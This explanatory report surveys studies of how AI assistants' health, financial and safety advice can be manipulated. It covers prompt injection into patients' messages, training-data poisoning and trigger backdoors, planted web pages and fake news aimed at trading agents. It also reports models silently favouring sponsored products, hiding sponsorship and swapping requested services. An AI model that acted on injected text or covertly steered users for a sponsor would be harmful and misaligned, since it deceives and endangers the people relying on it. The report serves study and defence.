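Visible separation is only part of OpenAI's promise. An operator could put an advertisement in its own labelled box and still tilt the answer above it. SE Ranking's figures come closer to testing whether this happens. ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of advertising placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. The low figure for ChatGPT is mildly reassuring, but neither figure has a baseline. A large retailer might appear in many answers whether or not it advertises, and an answer can favour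 a company without citing its website.

A better test would compare answers to the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, and include similar companies that do not advertise. It would need to ask each question many times because ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this does not show that the recommendations stayed the same, since users could keep trusting answers that had changed without their knowledge.

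### Advertisements inside the answer

Researchers have designed systems for generative advertising. In one design, advertisers bid for a place in a section of the answer, and the system weighs each bid against the product's relevance. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that auctions space inside its answers this way. They also point out that an advertiser could buy influence without any mention of its product. An insurer, for example, might pay for answers that dwell on the risks of being uninsured but contain no brand name for a label to identify.

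Generative advertising could also keep benefiting advertisers after they stop paying. Developers use people's reactions to answers to train later models. Wu and Bao warn that if some of those answers contain sponsored material, a model may learn to favor what was advertised without any record that someone paid for it.

### Telling the model to promote a sponsor

A promotional instruction is the simplest of these methods for an operator, since it takes only a sentence or two of hidden text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to one. Each model played a travel assistant whose operator earned commission from certain airlines. The instruction encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model chose between a sponsored one and a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price.

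Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Since the cheaper flight was otherwise comparable, the rate without an instruction should be close to zero. The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthier, on average to 64.1% of those with privileged occupations and 48.6% of those with disadvantaged ones.

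The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%, even though Claude was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight. These omissions could breach American rules on deceptive advertising.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The main finding held up: the open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. The repeat also showed how fragile such measurements are. It first found a failure to disclose sponsorship in only 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original, because the AI judge had counted the word "sponsoring" in the models' private reasoning as telling the user. The rate rose sharply after Maier and colleagues corrected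 the error.

Both teams also tested harmful products. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models named a lender or this type of loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they could include warnings against such loans, though a manual check suggested that these were rare. In Wu and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended the harmful loans in 71% of cases.

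In the flight tests, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% in the open models and to zero in the two OpenAI models when users first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, and the instruction mainly affected which flight they recommended when nobody asked for a comparison. Few users would think to ask unless they already suspected bias.

These experiments measure what models do when an operator gives them such an instruction, and neither team showed that a major assistant's operator does so. The risk may be greater on travel and shopping sites, which already run their own assistants and have an interest in what those assistants recommend. OpenAI's promise about advertising covers ChatGPT's answers, but not those of a retailer's assistant built on the same model. The boundary between advertising and advice is also changing within ChatGPT.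 In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots sponsored by a business that users can open by clicking an advertisement. Users choose to open these sales chatbots, but the conversation still takes place inside a product that otherwise promises independent advice.

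## What can manipulation do to health advice?

Drug companies have long advertised to doctors and, in the United States, directly to patients. If an AI assistant reads such an advertisement, the company can influence the assistant's medical advice without hacking it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai measured how large this influence is in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published on 11 November 2026.

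### A drug advertisement before the question

Omar's team gave twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. It received the case either alone or immediately after a real drug advertisement, with everything else unchanged. The advertisement was clearly labeled and described the product, but did not ask the model to recommend it. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, according to Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026).

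The difference is 12.6 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients with cases like these, the models would recommend the advertised drug to 350 without the advertisement and to 476 with it. About a quarter of those 476 patients would therefore have received a different recommendation without the advertisement. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the team analysed 258,559 responses, but the 33 cases cover only a small part of medicine.

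The average hides large differences between companies. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, Jeannot (2026) reports shifts of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models in the test (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. The test used February 2026 versions, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

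The advertised drug went from 0% to 100% of choices in four combinations of model and case, two of which involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. Such complete reversals were rare, since 12 models and 33 cases make nearly 400 possible combinations.

**The shift is hard to see.** Dapagliflozin is a standard treatment for heart failure, so a doctor who checked that answer against the guidelines would find nothing wrong with it. Many of the other shifts also moved the choice from one acceptable drug to another. Omar told Shryock that he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared". A safety test that counts harmful answers would miss the effect too. It appears only when someone compares many answers with and without the advertisement, and a patient sees just one. The patient can still be worse off, because acceptable drugs differ in price, side effects and convenience.

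The answers gave few clues about the advertising. When the models wrote free text, they mentioned the advertisement in 29.9% of responses, and Jeannot gives a range from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. The models' stated confidence did not change. The repetition does not prove that those arguments changed the model's choice, since any answer that recommends a drug tends to list its advantages. But a patient would usually read the company's selling points as the assistant's own medical reasoning.

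Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The models' medical knowledge seems to have limited the effect of honest advertisements. Fake web pages can influence models more, at least in shopping advice, where the twelve models Luo and Chen tested recommended invented supplements in 60.0% of cases.

**Does this happen in real assistants?** The experiment put the advertisement into the model's input. If OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's advertisements separate from its answers, as it promises, the 12.6-point result does not apply to ChatGPT. It is more relevant to generative advertising and to assistants that call outside tools that return advertisements. The label was also in the model's input, so a patient would learn of the advertisement only if the assistant's screen or answer disclosed it.

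Jeannot also notes that the team tested only a single advertisement and a single question per conversation, and did not test specialised medical tools. Real conversations are longer, and a patient who asks about alternatives might get a more balanced answer, as users did when they asked for a comparison table in Maier and colleagues' flight tests.

The 35% baseline may not be neutral either. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they would have raised costs substantially. Unless someone arranged this, it is bias and not manipulation, but it means that years of ordinary marketing may influence an assistant's advice before any advertisement reaches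 it. A patient also gains little by asking a second assistant, which may share the same preference.

### Rewriting the patient's message

An attacker who can alter what the patient sends has far more power than an advertiser. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. In the simulation, software between the patient and the assistant adds text to the patient's question, and the model receives the whole message as if the patient had written it.

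The main experiment used three small, inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Lee and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation. The patient describes a complaint, the model assesses it, and the patient asks for treatment. The model makes its main recommendation, the patient asks whether it is safe, and the model gives follow-up advice. The attacker's text was inserted with the patient's request for treatment.

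The content of the text depended on how dangerous the target product was. For products with some plausible use, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure or the opioid oxycodone for a cough, the text tied the product to the patient's circumstances. For the most dangerous drugs, it cited invented studies or guidelines. In one such scenario, the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. In another, the attacker wanted it to recommend the painkiller meperidine to a patient taking a type of antidepressant that interacts dangerously with it.

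The researchers ran 12 scenarios three times on each of three models, for 108 conversations with the attack and 108 without. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the conversations with the attack (94.4%) and in four of those without it (3.7%).

| Model | Unsafe main recommendation under attack | Unsafe advice still present at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
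| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. It refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and oxycodone in three of the six conversations about coughs.

The last column matters because the patient had by then asked about safety, as a careful person would. Unsafe advice persisted after that question in 75 of 108 conversations, but the attack did not cause all of it. In the four opioid scenarios, unsafe advice remained at the end of 18 of 36 attacked conversations, and the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at the end of 10 of 36 conversations without an attack.

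The paper's more detailed figures are less reliable. It reports 33 successes in 36 conversations for the scenarios with the greatest potential harm, but it lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 conversations. Its breakdown by type of scenario also mentions only one unsafe answer without an attack, although the total is four. Neither inconsistency changes the main result, because the gap between attacked and normal conversations is very large whichever figures are used.

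**Larger models.** In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then their companies' leading models. This time they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. In its other run, Claude repeated the planted material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug in five runs without the attack.

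Five runs are enough to prove that the attack can work, but too few to estimate how often. An attack that worked 80% of the time would still succeed in all five runs in about a third of such tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The follow-up is therefore too small to rank the three models. It also covers only one drug and one wording of the attack, and all three companies now offer newer models.

The prompt injections that Lee and colleagues tested had to get inside the patient's own message. They suggest this could happen through a compromised browser extension or plug-in, which the attacker would first have to get onto the patient's device. They also write that prompt injections "require no privileged access", which is true of an instruction hidden on a public web page but not of their own attack. The route matters because hidden web-page instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases in Chen and colleagues'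 test. That test also used newer models and other questions, but the route probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, since an assistant is meant to follow its user's instructions.

Even a model that resisted every injection would not protect patients if such software rewrote the answer on the screen instead. The 94.4% measures how often these models acted on text that appeared to come from the patient. The experiment did not measure how many patients face such software.

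False advice can also reach a model through a medical record, without any instruction attached. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one made-up recommendation to each. One of these told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Across more than a million prompts, nine models often repeated the false advice. An attacker would need permission to edit the record, or a way to get a false document into it. A hospital employee could also write the same sentence by mistake, and the model could not distinguish the error from an attack.

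### Poisoning what the model learns

When someone poisons the training data, the false material becomes part of the model that everyone uses, so the attacker doesn't need access to any patient's device. The difficulty is getting the material into the training set and then waiting for a developer to train on it.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by replacing a small part of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation and examining the resulting models. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's leader works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

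The smallest amount of false text that made a model more likely to spread medical errors was 0.001% of the training tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that is one million tokens, roughly the length of the Bible.

It is less clear how much worse the advice became. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens. The poisoning did not cause all of these errors, because a clean model also makes medical mistakes. In other versions of the model, misinformation made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens, 500 to 1,000 times as much, according to Alber and colleagues' supplement. TechSpot reports that these versions also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

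Alber and colleagues' abstract describes a simulated data-poisoning attack on The Pile. NYU Langone's summary can give the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but outside researchers cannot alter the training data of a finished commercial model. The study is evidence of what poisoned data would do, but it does not show that any public assistant was trained on such data.

**Why standard tests missed it.** The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public tests that researchers routinely use for medical models. These tests consist largely of exam questions from across medicine, few of which touch the poisoned topic. A model can therefore score well and still give false information about a particular vaccine or operation when a patient asks an open question, so a good score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. *Medical large language models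 are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, an earlier study from 2024, found the same pattern when researchers planted false medical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They checked the method on 1,025 false facts and found that performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

**Checking answers against a knowledge graph.** Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The check flags relationships in an answer that do not match those in the graph. Poisoned training data cannot change the graph because it is fixed and separate from the model. NYU Langone says the check works with any model and runs on ordinary consumer hardware.

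The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall, R) with the share of flags that are correct (precision, P), was 85.7%. From these two numbers one can work out the precision:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), so P = (F1 × R) ÷ (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm, and the proportion would be much higher in normal use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, among 10,000 real answers of which 100 were harmful, it would catch 92 and also flag more than 2,200 harmless answers. A hospital might accept that if a second check could easily dismiss the false alarms, but patients who saw a warning on almost every fourth answer would soon learn to ignore warnings.

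The check would probably flag an answer that called thalidomide safe in pregnancy, because the graph should contain no such relationship. But it would miss an advertisement's influence when the recommendation moved from one suitable heart drug to another, since both drugs treat the condition.

**Does poisoning get harder as models grow?** In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more data. At 0.001%, poisoning a model trained on ten trillion tokens would require 100 million tokens of misinformation. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour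 that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the phrase made the model write gibberish.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were too few. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data of the 13-billion-parameter models. To reach the 0.001% share in Alber and colleagues' study, the attacker would have needed about 2.6 million tokens, six times as many.

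This result undermines the idea that size alone protects a model, but it does not show that 250 documents could make an assistant give false medical advice. A trigger phrase is rare, so almost nothing else in the training data affects how the model responds to it. A false claim about a common vaccine, however, competes with many accurate pages about that vaccine, and their number grows with the training set. Souly and colleagues' result might therefore apply more to an obscure supplement or a rare disease than to a well-known treatment. A backdoor would also be an awkward way to mislead patients, because the patient, or something acting on the patient's messages, would have to supply the trigger.

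In another experiment, closer to harmful advice, Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They did this during fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But a backdoor that switched a model's language gradually weakened when they continued to train the model on clean text. Commercial models go through a great deal of further training and are larger than 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much of a planted medical claim would survive in one of them.

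### Has manipulated advice harmed patients?

None of these experiments measured harm to a patient. Omar's team did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. Lee and colleagues simulated the patients, and Alber and colleagues assessed what their models wrote. To be harmed, a patient would have to believe the advice, obtain the drug and take it. A doctor would normally have to prescribe a drug such as thalidomide, and a pharmacist would have to dispense it. People can buy red ginseng without either, and it was among the products that Lee and colleagues' attack promoted most reliably.

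Evidence of commercial steering in real health assistants is also thin. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a research synthesis from October 2026, found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. The evidence was stronger in other fields. In one study of software development, seven models systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had asked for. The synthesis treats such findings as proof that the mechanism exists, but not as evidence of how large the effect would be in medicine. Omar's study appeared a month later and measured the effect for drug advertising, though still in a laboratory.

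Ordinary errors are a separate and large problem. PPC Land reports on a Stanford study of medical test cases in which nobody manipulated the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1, GPT-5 made 14.5 and GPT-4o mini made 40.1. The study measured errors in test answers and did not count injured patients.

Such errors would make it harder to identify manipulation that did cause an injury. A doctor whose patient had followed dangerous advice from an AI assistant would have good reason to suspect an ordinary mistake, and the answer alone would seldom show whether it was one. Investigators would need a record of everything the model received, including the message as it arrived, any saved notes, the pages it fetched and any advertising. Even that record would not reveal poisoned training data. A drug advertisement might cause no injury to investigate,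 because the patient would have received a suitable drug and would have no reason to complain.

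## What can manipulation do to financial advice?

Manipulated financial advice can send someone to a fraudulent website or phone number, steer them towards an expensive or risky product, or lead many people to buy or sell the same asset at once. The evidence is strongest for fraud, because researchers have found real scam sites and phone numbers in the answers of public AI assistants, and some victims have reported losses. Steering towards expensive or risky products has appeared mostly in controlled tests, and the evidence on whole markets comes from simulations.

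### Fake shops and login pages

In September 2026 Podqi, an anti-counterfeiting company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, from Lululemon to much smaller names. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 8% of ChatGPT's answers, 4% of Gemini's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Across the three chatbots, about one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky shop (0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05).

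*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the sites Podqi counted as "risky" were shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a fraudster takes them over. The rate depended heavily on the question, with risky sites turning up in 16% of answers about international delivery and regional websites, and about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. The overall share fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of the test, both in September.

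Podqi has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells protection against such sites. The test does not show how many shoppers clicked or lost money. It also does not show that anyone built the sites to deceive AI, because a fake shop made for ordinary search engines could turn up in the same answers. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's shopping results, including copies of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. Android Authority reports that researchers suspect deliberate "AI poisoning" in that case, but this has not been confirmed.

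False login pages are rarer but more dangerous, since they can capture a bank password. In June, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers, and it reported the results in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. In one, Copilot's first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

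A year earlier, Netcraft published a much higher figure. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, reported that 34% of the 131 web addresses a model gave for 50 brands did not belong to the brand. Most of those were unregistered or inactive, and the rest belonged to unrelated businesses. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that assistants became 20 times safer. The 2025 model mostly made up addresses that a criminal could have registered later, while the 2026 assistants found pages that criminals were already running.

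### Scam telephone numbers

The clearest evidence that fraudsters are deliberately targeting assistants involves phone numbers. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind. The attackers planted pages on hacked government and university websites, among other places, so that assistants would present the scammers' phone numbers as official airline reservation and support lines. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the affected products.

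It is less clear how often this happens. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, put 178 questions about companies' phone numbers to seven AI search tools for *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. An incorrect number may be out of date or belong to another department, so the 36% error rate doesn't measure how often fraud occurs.

Some people have lost money. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), another AI-generated entry in its incident database, mentions financial losses and unauthorised charges after people called numbers from AI Overviews. Tech Edition (2025) describes a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for the call centre of Swiggy, a food delivery company with no customer phone line. He may have found the number in an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer, but Google's AI Mode also listed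 numbers as customer service contacts when someone tried a similar search.

### Steering people towards a product

Assistants sometimes name financial products that nobody asked about. *AI Financial Advice*, a study from August 2026, collected prompts from survey respondents and examined the advice a model gave them. Fewer than 3% of respondents named a specific investment, yet Vanguard products appeared in 7% of the answers, products from its competitor iShares in 3.4%, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9%. Nobody had tampered with these answers, and Vanguard built its reputation on cheap funds, so the advice may have been good. But a sponsor would value being named in such an answer, because the user has not asked for a comparison.

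Models also have investment preferences of their own. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on hypothetical scenarios with arguments on both sides. Most preferred shares in large companies and strategies that bet against recent price movements, and the models often kept to their first judgement when the evidence contradicted it. This is bias rather than manipulation, but an operator might be able to exploit it. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) investigates whether someone with access to a model's internals can move an investment preference towards a chosen target by adjusting a single neuron, a small unit in the model's network. Someone could use this technique to correct a bias as well as to create one.

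Outsiders can manipulate a model's advice only through what it reads. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested models on long analyst reports and found that their investment decisions agreed with the analyst's rating significantly more often when the report included it. Fake opinions placed in the reports could also sway the models, and larger models were not necessarily more independent. Following a genuine analyst's rating may sometimes be reasonable, since it is evidence, but a model cannot easily distinguish it from one that a seller made up. Planted web pages can have a similar effect, as Chen and colleagues found with their citation chains.

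Sponsored payday loans produced the most extreme results. In trials by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o always mentioned them to a user in financial distress, but it promoted sponsored study tools to a user with an easy mathematics problem in only 4 of 100 trials. The researchers suggest that newer GPT models have learned to leave out pointless sponsored products but not predatory loans. Asking for a comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored flight recommendations, but they doubt it would help with loans, because someone who needs money urgently cannot shop around.

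These experiments don't cover a common and less conspicuous case: a sponsor pays to have an assistant recommend an expensive fund over a cheap one that holds much the same shares. The higher fee would reduce the investor's savings gradually, rather than causing sudden ruin as in Microsoft's cryptocurrency scenario.

### What a higher fee costs

Suppose someone invests $10,000 for 30 years at a return of 5% a year before fees. If the fund deducts a yearly fee f from the return, the final value is

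10,000 × (1 + 0.05 − f)³⁰

| Yearly fee | Calculation | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 × 1.049³⁰ | about $42,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 × 1.04³⁰ | about $32,430 |

The expensive fund leaves the investor about $9,570 poorer, which is almost as much as the original investment and 30% of the profit from the cheaper fund. The difference is only about $90 in the first year, but it grows because the investor also loses the returns that the money paid in fees would have earned.

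The investor may never notice the loss, whereas someone who pays a fake shop finds out when nothing arrives. The expensive fund is legal, its value rises in most years, and investors are never billed for the fee. An assistant could recommend the fund without saying anything false. If a sponsor moved 10,000 out of a million such investors to the expensive fund, those 10,000 would end up with about $96 million less in total.

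### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

Assistants make so many mistakes about money that a wrong answer is weak evidence of manipulation. In *Artificial Authority* (2026), the company Saturn put 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt to 18 models and found mistakes in 57% of answers. That number is less alarming than it first appears, given the details in Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were omissions. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or between 3% and 4% of all answers.

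The models made mistakes on 88% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, passed 61% of all questions. Free models failed 63% of the time, compared with 49% for paid ones. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people distrust general-purpose chatbots.

Mistakes caused by manipulation would repeatedly favour the same fund, lender or coin, whereas an ordinary mistake, such as forgetting a tax deadline, usually benefits no particular company. A consistent bias proves little by itself, because models also become biased towards certain brands in training. An investigator would have to show that the bias appeared or grew when a sponsorship began or planted pages went online.

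Figures on losses also do not show how many were caused by manipulation. PBS News' *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Some of these people may have followed manipulated advice, but others probably followed advice that was unintentionally wrong, or sound advice about an investment that happened to fall.

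### Moving many investors at once

False news moved markets long before AI assistants existed. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the American technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes.

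Some investors now let trading agents, programs built on a language model, read the news and place orders for them. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how easily false news could mislead one. They built an agent on GPT-4o-mini and had it make about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 American shares, comparing false information with instructions telling the agent to ignore its rules. An attack succeeded if it changed the order the agent would otherwise have placed.

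The instructions succeeded in 14% of runs and the false information in 62%. False facts also usually worked better than commands in shopping and search tests. Two short reports of scandals among a company's executives changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. Much of the effect came from presentation. When Wang and Saxena removed cues such as a named source, the success rate for the same claim could fall from 100% to zero. In separate runs, 87% of the changed orders went in the direction the attacker intended, so the attacker could usually control whether the agent bought or sold.

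The effect also depended on what the agent had been about to do. Fake technical indicators changed its decision in 91% of runs when it had been about to do nothing, but in 12% when it had been about to buy. Using a better model protected only partly against manipulation. GPT-4o resisted the fake indicators but still acted on false facts in 93% of runs, and GPT-5 did no better.

The test agent's setup made it easier to manipulate, because it had no tools to look for a second report and its instructions told it to treat news as evidence. Other experiments have found smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes one in which fake news, refined using the agent's reactions, changed 26.7% of trades. In another, altering a single day's headlines reduced a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at most.

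**From one agent to a market.** In a second paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three newer models shares in a company. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash all sold all their shares after one fake headline, and again after the Emulex press release. Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that behaved the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one headline crashed the market in every run. The trading pause that American exchanges use for sudden price moves never started in 300 headline runs, but automatic halts and loss limits outside the model did prevent the crashes.

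Such agents could do damage without an attacker. In a simulation, a crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when 400 of them sold because prices were falling. How far this applies to real markets depends on how much of the trading such agents control and how alike they are. The simulated agents all sold everything within one decision cycle. Robinhood's customers presumably use different models and instructions and own different shares, so their agents would be less likely to sell at the same time.

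An assistant that only gives advice should move a market more slowly, because each user has to read the answer, decide and place an order. But a fraudster who owned a rarely traded share or a new cryptocurrency might not need a crash to profit. They could plant praise for it online, then sell to people who followed an assistant's advice to buy it. Neither of Wang and Saxena's papers tested this scheme on human investors.

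### When the assistant can pay

Some AI agents can spend their users' money. Robinhood's customers can already let an agent buy shares for them, and a personal agent could buy ordinary goods in the same way.

An AI agent that buys financial products without asking the user lets planted material cause harm more directly. With an ordinary assistant, the user must still believe the recommendation and act on it. If half of users believe a bad recommendation and half of those buy the product, one in four bad recommendations leads to a purchase. With the agent, every one does, so the same planted page causes four times as many bad purchases.

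Ordinary sales techniques not designed for AI can also sway an AI agent. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, as a shopper in a simulated online shop. Without sponsored listings, it bought the best product for the user's request every time. When the shop placed its preferred products near the top of the search results, labelled as sponsored, it bought the best product only 63.3% of the time. In one especially strong case, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised purchases of that product from 0 of 60 trials to 48 of 60.

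Placement alone was enough to sway the agent here, even with a visible label and without the hidden instructions used in the flight tests. The user would probably never see that label, because the agent reads the search results for them. Asking the user to confirm the purchase would bring them back into the decision, but a confirmation screen with only the chosen product wouldn't show that a better one was further down the page.

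## What can manipulation do to public safety advice?

Public safety advice is advice that many people's physical safety depends on, such as whether to evacuate, how to avoid infection in an outbreak, whether a rumour about an attack is true, or whether a product is dangerous. A false answer can mislead a whole town at once, much as one fake headline made hundreds of simulated trading agents sell together. Researchers have found planted claims in AI assistants' answers about current events, and assistants have given false information during real emergencies. There is much less evidence that anyone has deliberately planted false safety advice.

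Only some false claims about a disaster affect safety. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) grades such claims by what would happen if people believed them. It gives the lower grade to the claim that President Biden was slow to answer a governor's calls after a hurricane, because believing this would not normally change anyone's decision to evacuate or access to aid. The claim that FEMA, the American disaster agency, is deliberately refusing aid to victims gets the higher grade, presumably because people who believe it may not ask for help.

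### Why emergencies are exposed

In the first hours of an emergency, people look for information before reliable sources have published much. This creates a data void, a question with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give the example of the 2017 mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas. False claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information, and searches for the town's name brought them up. Search engines can make this worse by favouring recent pages.

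An assistant can also hide a lack of reliable sources. Search results that are all blogs and fringe forums look odd in a list, but a fluent answer makes the same material look ordinary. The model can't rely on prior knowledge, as it can with well-known phone brands, because the event happened after its training. People close to a fire also have little time to check sources.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined 31% of questions about the news in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they had adopted live web search. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Part of this rise came from answering more questions. In 2024 the chatbots repeated a false claim in 18 of every 69 answers, or 26%. At that rate, answering every question would have raised the share from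 18% to 26%. The further rise to 35% suggests that the answers also got worse.

Guerra and colleagues tested how easily a single planted page can fill a data void. They invented 56 harmless false claims, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. The planted pages appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a cited source. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, so about 22% of all answers passed it on without a warning (0.296 × 0.732 ≈ 0.22). Sceptical questions reduced the planted pages' success rate only slightly.

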